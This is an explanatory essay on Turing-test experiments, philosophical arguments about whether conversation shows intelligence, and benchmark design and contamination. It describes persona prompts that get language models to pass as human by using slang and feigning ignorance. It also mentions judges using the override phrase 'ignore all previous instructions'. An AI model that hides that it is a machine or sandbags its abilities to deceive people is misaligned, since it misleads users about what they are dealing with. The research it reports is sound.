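The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a less ambiguous one. In its first version, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

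The machine therefore has to match the man's rate of success. A machine that fools the interrogator in 30 games out of 100 has done as well as the men if they also succeed in 30, but has fallen short if they succeed in 50. Most later experimenters left out the game with the man and compared the machine with 50%, the rate expected if judges guessed. Turing's article is also somewhat unclear about whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or just a person, and experimenters have generally chosen a person.

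The same article contains a forecast that people often mistake for a pass mark. Turing expected that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures are part of his prediction, not the criterion for passing. In 1952, Turing said a machine would need "at least 100 years" to pass, a remark quoted in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026). The two statements are compatible if passing requires more than fooling 30% of interrogators.

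In 2014, at an event for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, the organizers mistakenly announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. They had confused the test with Turing's forecast, which they cited as justification. Goostman played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its clumsy conversation. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot entered. Its silver medal required fooling half the judges in a three-player game, and no program ever won it.

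### The early assistants with one witness

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, began with a simpler game. A judge talks with one hidden witness for five minutes, then decides whether it is a person or a program. They ran this game on a public website for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and repeated it as a controlled experiment with about 500 paid participants for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). They included ELIZA, the keyword program of the 1960s, to check that judges could recognize a weak machine. The table gives the share of games in which judges decided the witness was human.

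| Witness | Public website, 2023 | Controlled experiment, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% with the best prompt | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% |

Much of GPT-3.5's large rise probably came from its prompt. For the second experiment, Jones and Bergen gave both models an updated version of the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4. The participants were also different, so the prompt may not explain the whole rise.

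Whether GPT-4 passed depends on whether it is compared with chance or with real people. Judges took it for human 54% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, the standard that Jones and Bergen had set in advance. But each judge met only one witness, and the judges who met a real person took that person for human 67% of the time, significantly more often. At these rates, judges facing an equal mix of people and GPT-4 would be right in about 56% of games, only slightly better than chance.

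A third of the human witnesses failed to convince anyone that they were human. Jones and Bergen thought this reflected people's rising opinion of AI. Once machines are good at conversation, judges can no longer assume that a competent reply comes from a person, so they start to suspect everybody. About 1.5 million people played "Human or Not?", an online game of two-minute chats, and players who were talking to a bot recognized it only 60% of the time.

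### Two witnesses and a persona

A judge who talks to a single witness can only compare its replies with a general idea of how people type. In Turing's three-player game, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and knows that exactly one of them is human. Judges in this version had identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2026) reported 1,023 such games, each lasting up to five minutes, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The players, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, took turns as judges and witnesses. Judges saw both conversations on a split screen. A typical conversation had about eight messages, so a judge could ask each witness roughly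 four questions.

Some of the models received a persona prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The others received only the rules, some recent news, and a statement that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. Each percentage below is the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

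| Machine | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 more than passed the test, as judges chose it over the real person nearly three times out of four. This figure can't be a measure of how human the program is, since a machine can't be more human than a person. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a program can fit that idea better than a randomly chosen student does.

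The bottom of the table supports this explanation. GPT-4o without a persona was about as convincing as ELIZA, despite being far more capable. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI, whereas GPT-4o behaved much as they expected. With a persona, GPT-4o had convinced judges 77% of the time in a two-player game.

The undergraduates were harder to fool than the online participants. They could ask a fellow student about campus life, and they asked more logic and maths questions, but they also did better with almost every other kind of question.

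In practice, the judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. The most accurate judges typed something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, whereas in the 2024 experiment judges who asked them were right 75% of the time. These questions may have become less useful as models improved, but the different format could also explain the change.

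Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that lasted exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models passed again. Longer conversations may still have helped the judges a little. Among online participants in the five-minute games, LLaMa had scored 65% and ELIZA 27%. Both rates were lower in the longer games, though each drop is small enough to be due to chance.

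### Why a machine has to hide what it knows

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%. The models without a persona were also told to pass as human, so willingness to lie can't explain the difference. They apparently couldn't work out how to do it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

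Part of the explanation is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. It rewards complete, polite and carefully written answers, while a student earning course credit by chatting to a stranger writes short, careless ones. The persona prompt for the 2024 experiment, which Jones and Bergen printed in full, counteracts this training. It told GPT-4 to type mostly in lowercase, misspell words, never use a full sentence where a word or two would do, and not try very hard to convince anyone. It also supplied recent news, including that some people thought GPT-4 showed sparks of AGI. The software delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

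The same prompt told GPT-4 that it was bad at maths, didn't know much, and spoke only a few languages. An assistant can explain photosynthesis, translate Finnish and recite the kings of Denmark within a minute, which no ordinary person can do. A judge who sees it do all three can tell that it is a machine, even though each answer is correct. To pass, a model must therefore give worse answers than it could. In the three-player games, judges were especially accurate when they chose a witness as human because it had not known something.

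Pretended ignorance also hides real weaknesses. A witness that claims to be bad at maths can refuse a sum it would have got wrong, and nobody can tell whether it was unable or pretending. Goostman's technology was much weaker, but its claimed age and nationality hid its weaknesses in the same way. Temtsin and colleagues see similar social engineering in the prompt for GPT-4.

Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions. ELIZA consists of little else, and a developer could train the persona into a model so that it needed no prompt. They also argue that tricks of style can't fully explain the result, because in the three-player game a machine has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. Their reply seems right but incomplete. The persona works only if the model can already keep up a character in unplanned conversation. But the human witnesses weren't coached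 this way, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

### A test that GPT-4 Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues thought that none of these experiments had followed Turing closely enough. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they put the judge and the witnesses in separate rooms, excluded people who studied computer science or philosophy from the games against the computer, and set no time limit. Judges correctly identified the machine, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 called GPT-4 Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. The result has appeared in preprints since January 2025, most recently in an August 2026 revision.

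They also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, which gives the comparison he asked for. Judges were right in 16 of 37 games (43%), so the men fooled them slightly more often than not, though the result was not significantly different from guessing. At least with these players, Turing's own standard was therefore close to the 50% that other researchers had used for convenience, and GPT-4 Turbo fell far short of it.

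Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers reported passes. Their judges took an average of 14 minutes to decide about the computer and 24 minutes to decide about the man and the woman. But game length did not significantly predict whether the judge was right. This is weak evidence either way, because judges made only one mistake in 37 games against the computer, which left little variation to explain. They also mention an earlier three-player test in which judges had seven minutes and caught ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten, so an older model could fail without a long conversation.

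A Finnish experiment makes time an even less likely explanation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit, and their games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because Finnish makes up little of the training data and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Instead, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Sixteen participants at some point took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They did so in 23 rounds but were right in only two, usually because the machine had written the colloquial answer.

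The Finnish games were long mainly because players had to act as judge and witness at once. Judges asked about five questions on average, so the games were closer to the five-minute games in number of questions than in length. The researchers also told ChatGPT to match the length of the human's answer, so judges couldn't use length as a clue. With 33 firm verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could have been from about 35% to 67%.

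| | Jones and Bergen, first games | Jones and Bergen, longer games | Temtsin and colleagues | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4 Turbo | ChatGPT 5.2 |
| Role | Introverted young person who uses slang | Same | Local student who writes formally | Ordinary young Finn, in a prompt that the model wrote |
| Time | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes | No limit, 14 minutes on average | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes |
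| Judges | US undergraduates and paid online participants | Paid online participants | People at a New Zealand university | Volunteers in Finland |
| Correct verdicts | 27% | 41% | 97% | 47% |

Any two of these columns differ in at least two ways, so no comparison between them can isolate a cause. The gap between 27% and 97% might come from the model, since GPT-4.5 was more than a year newer than GPT-4 Turbo. The New Zealand prompt could explain it equally well. It asked for formal language, up to two sentences at a time, with frequent grammatical mistakes, and few students write like that in a chat. It also told the model to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do unless the software around it adds the delay. The judges may matter too, because they could ask a supposed fellow student about their own university.

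Testing GPT-4 Turbo and a newer model with both prompts, using the same kind of judges, could separate these explanations. Until someone does this, the failure is good evidence about GPT-4 Turbo with that prompt, but weak evidence for the wider claim by Temtsin and colleagues that reports of language models passing are premature, because a different prompt might have produced a better performance. The successes are also limited evidence, since they show that judges failed to recognize a particular model playing a particular character in a conversation of a few questions.

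The Finnish prompt changes one conclusion from the American games. Segersven and Henttonen told the model about the experiment and asked it to write instructions for a convincing imitator. It recommended short answers, small hesitations, occasional forgetfulness and no lists, with the aim of seeming ordinary, not intelligent or helpful. So a 2026 model, when asked, could work out how to imitate a person, which researchers had needed to explain to GPT-4.5.

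### Tests for agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions toward a goal, such as operating a computer or moving a robot. A test made only of conversation leaves out most of these actions. The oldest proposed extension, the Total Turing Test, requires a robot that can pass for a person in what it does as well as what it writes. The Loebner Prize reserved its gold medal for a version of this test. No entrant won it, and Temtsin and colleagues know of no current technology that could. A related idea, the embodied Turing test, does not require the system to pass for a person. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of comparisons between brains and neural networks, describes it as requiring an AI system to sense and act in the physical world as skilfully as its living counterpart.

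Other researchers have changed who imitates and who judges. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions in which everyone was both a witness and a judge, and some participants still mistook models for people. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, removed people altogether. In their game, agent B talks to an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a different agent, A, with instructions to imitate B. Agent A passes if

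P(B identifies its partner correctly) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small allowance for doing slightly better than chance. If B is a person and A a machine, this is close to the two-player Turing test.

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 games among nine language models and scored each one on how well it imitated the others and how well it caught imitators. The ranking broadly agreed with established leaderboards, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at the top and the small Ministral 8B last. Imitation tracked ability much more closely here than in the test with human judges, who had rated ELIZA and GPT-4o about equal. The model judges also asked harder questions than the human judges had. Of the games whose questions the researchers could classify, 63% included at least one about mathematics, science, code or similar matters, although questions about style and identity were even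 more common.

Longer conversations helped some of these judges. When Gemini imitated Claude, Claude's accuracy as a judge rose from 40% after one exchange to 90% after three or more. Weak judges did not improve with extra turns, and Ministral kept mistaking Gemini for itself regardless of the conversation's length. If the same is true of human judges, a longer Turing test will be harder to pass only when the judges know what to ask.

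The new test can also fail an agent for reasons unrelated to ability. If every copy of B knows a secret password and asks its partner for it, no outsider can answer, however capable. To fix this, the researchers let A question a copy of B before the game so that A can learn the password.

The paper by Mitropolsky and colleagues has "agents" in its title, but all its experiments consisted of text messages between models, which didn't have to do anything outside the conversation. A Turing test of action would need a judge to compare, say, a week's work by a person with a week's work by an AI agent given the same tools and assignment. The agent would have to finish the work, and a persona that pleaded ignorance wouldn't help it much.

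## Whether conversation alone can establish intelligence

A machine that passes a Turing test has shown that some judges couldn't tell it from a person. People who conclude from this that the machine is intelligent usually rely on an argument with three premises:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, and we are right to do so.
2. The same words and actions should count just as much when they come from a machine.
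3. Some machines now say and do such things.

If all three are true, those machines have general intelligence. The argument is attractive because it starts from everyday life, where nobody examines a colleague's brain before deciding that she can think. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes Turing's comparison with an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it like a parrot. Turing imagined a machine whose sonnet compares someone to a summer's day. When an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. It is natural to think that anything able to keep answering like this must understand poetry.

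In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber explained why philosophers disagree about whether conversation alone can establish intelligence. Some think of intelligence like a bad cold. A child who coughs and complains may be faking, because a real cold also requires a germ. Others think of it like fluency in Italian. Fluency consists only of speaking the language well, so someone who has spoken perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking it.

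### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that shows every outward sign of intelligence but, he argued, has none. He began with all the strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A very large team picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might base them on what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

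The machine stores these conversations and only searches them. If the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. A more compact version stores a tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

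This machine would pass any Turing test of up to an hour, however clever the judge, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who seems to be a genius because he plays chess against two grandmasters at once, but who is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other.

Block wanted to refute the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, which takes only one conceivable counterexample. He mentioned a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe, but answered that the machine only had to be logically possible. He also didn't require a machine to think as people do. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because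 their minds worked differently. He claimed only that some ways of producing the right behaviour do not count as intelligent.

Block therefore rejects the second premise, at least for a listener who doesn't know how the machine works. But he accepts that we normally judge intelligence by behaviour and says only that behaviour can mislead. Behaviour is therefore still evidence of intelligence, but the evidence is weaker the more likely it is that something as simple as his table produced the behaviour.

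Some philosophers and computer scientists have disputed Block's example. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, set two ground rules for the debate. The first is that the table must be exhaustive and not depend on some vaguely imagined set of tricks. The second is that sentient beings must not have created it by acting out every possible response. The team that writes the table in Block's example comes close to breaking the second rule. If people had to think through every conversation to write it down, a great deal of intelligent thought went into the replies before the test.

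### How large the table would have to be

Shieber agreed that Block's machine was logically possible. He asked what a conversation could prove if we also assume the machine is no larger than the universe.

His argument first has to get from a few conversations to a general capacity. Suppose a machine has the capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions. A judge draws k sequences at random, and the machine replies sensibly to more than 75% of them. The probability that a machine below the halfway mark would do this well by luck is less than

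e^(−k/16)

For 100 sequences this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. (For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives only about 1 in 140 million. The slip does not affect the argument.)

The next step is to work out how much a table must store. English is quite predictable, and the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that it carries only about one bit of information per character. There are then about 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters, so every extra character that the judge may type doubles the size of the table. Covering only half of the texts saves just one character. Even if each reply took up a single bit, a table of S bits would run out when the judge had typed about

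n = log₂ S

characters. Shieber first estimated the storage capacity of the universe by assuming one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres wide, roughly the smallest scale at which physics allows anything to be stored. This gave 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up generously to 10²⁰⁰. He put the corresponding length at about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. He then cited work on quantum gravity that lowers the limit to about 10¹²⁰ bits, but did not recalculate the length. The same formula gives 120 × 3.32, or about 400 characters.

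The table below uses Shieber's figures of five characters per word and 200 spoken words per minute. Its first row applies his formula to GPT-3, assuming 16 bits for each of the model's 175 billion weights.

| Storage available | Bits | Characters before the table runs out | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's weights | 2.8 × 10¹² | 41 | 2.5 seconds |
| The universe, by the later limit | 10¹²⁰ | 399 | 24 seconds |
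| The universe, by Shieber's first estimate | 10²⁰⁰ | 664 | 40 seconds |
| A universe with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times that capacity | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 3,986 | 4 minutes |

A real chat assistant is far too small to store a reply for every possible conversation, so the physical limits of the universe hardly matter. A lookup table the size of GPT-3 would run out of space partway through the first question. A model of that size that replies sensibly to long, freely chosen questions can't be looking up whole conversations, so it must store something much more compact that applies to many cases and compute its replies from that.

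This is a real result, but programs that nobody would call generally intelligent can meet the same standard. ELIZA, for example, also worked from compact rules rather than a table of conversations. Shieber wrote that he had only defeated Block's objection and had not shown that passing a Turing test is enough for intelligence.

His statistics also assume that the judge draws questions at random from everything that anyone could ask. But Jones and Bergen found that human judges mostly make small talk. A program can therefore do well by preparing for what people usually say. Block had foreseen this when he wrote that people in a long test would get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Such a hybrid could enter an actual Turing test, although McDermott's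 rules exclude it from the debate about tables.

Block also argued that anyone who adds a limit on storage has already accepted that behaviour is not enough, because the limit is a condition on what happens inside the machine. Shieber replied that even if the condition concerns the inside, a conversation can still show whether the machine meets it. Block's further example, which needs no enormous table, is a computer that predicts someone's replies by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. He thought this machine was arguably not intelligent either. Far fewer people are likely to share that intuition, and Shieber reports that Block later said a similar claim, about a robot that runs a description of someone's psychology, went too far.

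### Questions that detect a human life

The cognitive scientist Robert French, in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), was concerned with machines that fail the test, rather than those that pass it, as the table does. He suggested that a judge could ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or for a computer company. People who grew up with English tend to give similar ratings, because the sound of the word calls up associations they have picked up over a lifetime without noticing. A judge could survey people beforehand and compare the machine's ratings with theirs. The ratings of a machine that had not lived a human life would differ enough to identify it, however well it could reason.

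French compared the Turing test to a test of flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. If the islanders count something as flying only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull, an aeroplane will fail. Similarly, an intelligent machine may fail the Turing test. Shieber regards this as uncontroversial, and it doesn't undermine the argument from behaviour, which draws a conclusion only when a machine passes.

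French assumed that a machine could acquire people's associations with words only by experiencing the world as people do. Language models have since trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and may well have absorbed many of these associations from it. A model that rates the made-up word "Flugblogs" as people do has learned something about how English speakers react to words. This helps it pass the test, but it is little evidence that the model can plan a project or find the mistake in a proof.

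### The claim in Nature

In February 2026, *Nature* published the most ambitious version yet of the argument from behaviour. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin et al., 2026) argued that it does. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote the paper with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen who ran Turing tests) and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science.

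Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the view that we judge other people by "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", that no single test is decisive, and that evidence accumulates. This view does not define intelligence as behaviour, so Block's lookup table does not refute it. The argument is an inference to the best explanation. A machine does many things that would normally require general intelligence, so general intelligence probably explains them. James Moor defended the Turing test in much the same way in 1976. Shieber recounts that a critic, Stalker, replied that a better explanation was that the machine was following a particular program.

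Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson summarized for their university:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

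They judged that the leading models of early 2026 met the first two. They considered the third unnecessary, because hardly anyone meets it and we still regard people as generally intelligent. They also thought that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike mind.

Most of the comment's answers to objections rely on the principle that nobody should ask more of a machine than of a person. When critics say that models invent facts, Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and often assert them confidently. They answer the objection that models have no bodies by arguing that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that physical disability did not diminish the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence.

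Chen and colleagues' reply about bodies fits badly with their starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Daniel Story pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous that some of those tasks involve controlling a body. The alien on the radio might be very intelligent and still not meet the definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" allows a few exceptions, but they would have to say how many.

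The comment's answer about learning is weaker. Models need far more examples than children do, and the comment replies that a chess master who took ten years to become one is just as good as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but this argument leaves out Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire new ones.

### Which premise the critics reject

Critics objected to all three of the claim's premises. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter on Daily Nous, pointed to the assumption that people have general intelligence, and doubted that Turing would have agreed with it. *Turing cycles*, a blog post from the same month, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer to the question in Nature is yes in one sense and no in another. The post does not dispute the evidence, but it replaces a single conclusion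 about general intelligence with many smaller ones about particular abilities, much as Alison Gopnik's view does.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the second premise. In his comment on Daily Nous he first cited the look-up table, which counts only against a definition, and then made a point that is harder to answer. When a person says something clever, we already know that she has a human brain, grew up among other people and went to school. That knowledge supports the conclusion that she is intelligent, and we have no such knowledge about a machine. Similarly, a quick glance in a grocery store is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit is real, but not for someone who knows that many people have been working hard to make imitation fruit. Maudlin concluded that asking for more evidence from a machine is ordinary good reasoning and not a bias against machines.

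In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) described language models as systems that engineers designed to deceive people who infer thought from behaviour. He considered it circular for AI developers to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it.

The charge is partly right. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to give answers that people rated highly, so if its answers impress people, that mainly shows that the training worked. But training for a skill does not make every test of it circular. A pupil who has practised long division and then solves new problems has learned long division. A test is circular when the training rewards the appearance of a skill and the test checks only that appearance. Salvaggio makes an exception for programming, where the code either runs or doesn't. Mathematical proofs that experts can check line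 by line deserve the same exception. His objection therefore seriously weakens the first tier of evidence in Nature but leaves much of the second intact.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expanded on a short reply they had published in Nature. They rejected the second premise because very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cited a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new. Nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. The paper also described a study in which language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the humans. But when the evidence was sparse or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold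 judgement, while the models still answered confidently.

This result also bears on the reply in Nature that people make things up too. People do, but in this study they were much better than the models at noticing when they lacked the evidence for an answer. The result may not count against judging by behaviour, because the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, including the confidence that people and models expressed. A different task involving people would reveal the pigeons' limits in the same way. Both examples suggest that agreement on one kind of output is poor evidence, and that testers should look for situations where competing explanations predict different results.

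The three also rejected the third premise. They thought that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues had weakened the definition. In their view, success on tests does not show such competence, because developers can train for the tests. They also cited estimates that AI can reliably do only a small part of the work in most occupations. But two of the studies they relied on date from 2023, so they are better evidence about the early assistants than about the models Chen and colleagues had in mind. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which they later revised to answer the comment in Nature, Subasioglu and Subasioglu added that the tiers are only as good as their tests. A high score may reflect ability or earlier exposure to the material, and adding up such scores does not measure one underlying capacity.

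Rapaport's article came out in January, just before the comment in Nature, and he would accept more of the argument than the other critics. He agrees that we judge people by their output and that a judge may treat machines the same way. He thinks a verdict of intelligence depends on the judge's response, just as the winner of a cooking competition is whoever pleases its particular judges. He distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation and take the replies at face value, from incredulous ones, who know what intelligence involves and look for what is missing. Language models have passed with credulous judges and mostly failed with incredulous ones, so Rapaport in effect rejects the third premise for any sufficiently careful judge.

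He lists 18 features that such a judge should look for, among them making and carrying out plans, acting without a prompt, remembering what one has been told and caring about truth. Some of the list was already doubtful when he wrote it. He saw no evidence that language models could make and carry out their own plans, although coding agents were by then adding features to programs and fixing errors after a single request. He acknowledged that models were improving almost daily and that some entries might be out of date.

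A few entries also conflict with Rapaport's own principle that only output matters. He grants that models seem to draw inferences and correct their beliefs, but objects that they have no separate module for doing so, which a judge who sees only the conversation can't know. Under his principle, the judge must accept the inferences if they are good, and can fail the model for bad ones without knowing how it works inside.

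### What the argument shows about the assistants of 2022 and 2023

Chen and colleagues based their case on the models of 2026, whereas the early assistants met the first tier at most. ChatGPT could read, write and hold an adequate conversation, though Bing Chat's argument about the year suggests that even this ability had limits. GPT-4 did well on professional exams but was far from winning a gold medal at an olympiad.

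The first tier is also the most vulnerable to the objections. We infer a great deal from a person's basic conversation because we already know so much about people. We lacked that background knowledge about ChatGPT, and its developers had trained it to produce replies that people liked. Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in 2023 that it was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared and could talk to us "in an eerily human way", according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The comparison is too generous to the chatbot, for a reason Maudlin gives in his comment. He would more readily credit an alien with intelligence because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, whereas a team of engineers built the chatbot.

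Many people had even less evidence, because they formed their opinions from conversations that someone else had held. Shieber explained why a transcript is weaker evidence for a reader than the conversation was for the judge who asked the questions. The judge knows whether the questions were free and unprepared, but a reader can't tell whether the judge kept to subjects that the program was known to handle well. Researchers in Shieber's field had learned to distrust published transcripts for this reason. The interview with LaMDA is a clear example of the problem, since Lemoine had both steered and edited it.

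The early conversations did show that these systems had learned something that carried over to new cases. Much of the time, they replied sensibly to questions that nobody could have listed in advance, and by Shieber's arithmetic no table that fits on a computer could have done that. But ChatGPT's failures on reworded puzzles suggest that what it had learned sometimes didn't carry over very far. The expert-level results that Chen and colleagues cite came from later models, so they can't show that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right to declare in 2023 that AGI had arrived.

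## What benchmarks add, and where they fail

Few people can tell whether an answer to an expert-level question is right just by reading it, so most evidence that a model works at an expert level comes from exams and benchmarks. Benchmarks have several other advantages over conversation. Every system gets the same items, so no model looks good because its users asked easier questions. The designers decide what counts as correct before anyone sees an answer. Good benchmarks also report how people did on the same items. The scores stay on record, so someone in 2026 can look up how GPT-4 did rather than rely on memories of using it.

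Chollet counted benchmarks among the main drivers of progress in AI, because anyone can repeat them cheaply and they apply the same test to every system. He also observed that researchers who optimize for one score tend to take shortcuts on everything the score doesn't measure.

### One item from writing to score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real report about public software. One report was about Django, a toolkit for building websites, whose login code searched the database even when there was no username to look for. A programmer fixed this by adding a line that stops the code early if the username or password is missing.

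The benchmark's builders turned the report into a test item by keeping its text, the code as it stood before the fix, and two sets of automatic tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other passes before and after the fix, so it catches changes that break something else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that three software engineers then independently checked each of 1,699 such items, and that 500 remained.

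The model receives the report and the old code but not the tests. It writes a change, and a program applies the change and runs all the tests. The item counts as solved only if every test passes, so nobody has to judge whether the answer sounds competent. Each solved item adds 0.2 percentage points to the model's score.

A benchmark's human baseline needs as much care as its test questions. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam depends on whom it was compared with. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* reported an objection from Martinez, a researcher at MIT, that the comparison group may have consisted of people who had already failed at least once. Against stronger candidates, the same answers would earn a lower percentile. Martinez also found that GPT-4 did particularly badly on essays compared with practising lawyers,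 according to New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Soon after GPT-4 came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that OpenAI might have tested the model on its training data.

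Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Another researcher, Horace He, had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If age made no difference, the chance that the ten problems it solved would be exactly the ten old ones is 1 in 184,756. The recent problems could have been harder, so Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on easy problems from different parts of 2021. It regularly solved those from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. Its training data ended that month, and contest problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week, so GPT-4 had probably memorized at least parts of the solutions.

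This did not inflate OpenAI's published Codeforces result, because the company had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very poorly. The exams are harder to judge. OpenAI had checked whether exam questions were in the training data by searching for exact matches to three random 50-character stretches of each question. This search could miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers. The bar exam seems to have been an exception, since OpenAI apparently had collaborators prepare a new one. Contamination is a good reason to distrust the exam results as a group, but nobody outside OpenAI could work out how many points to subtract.

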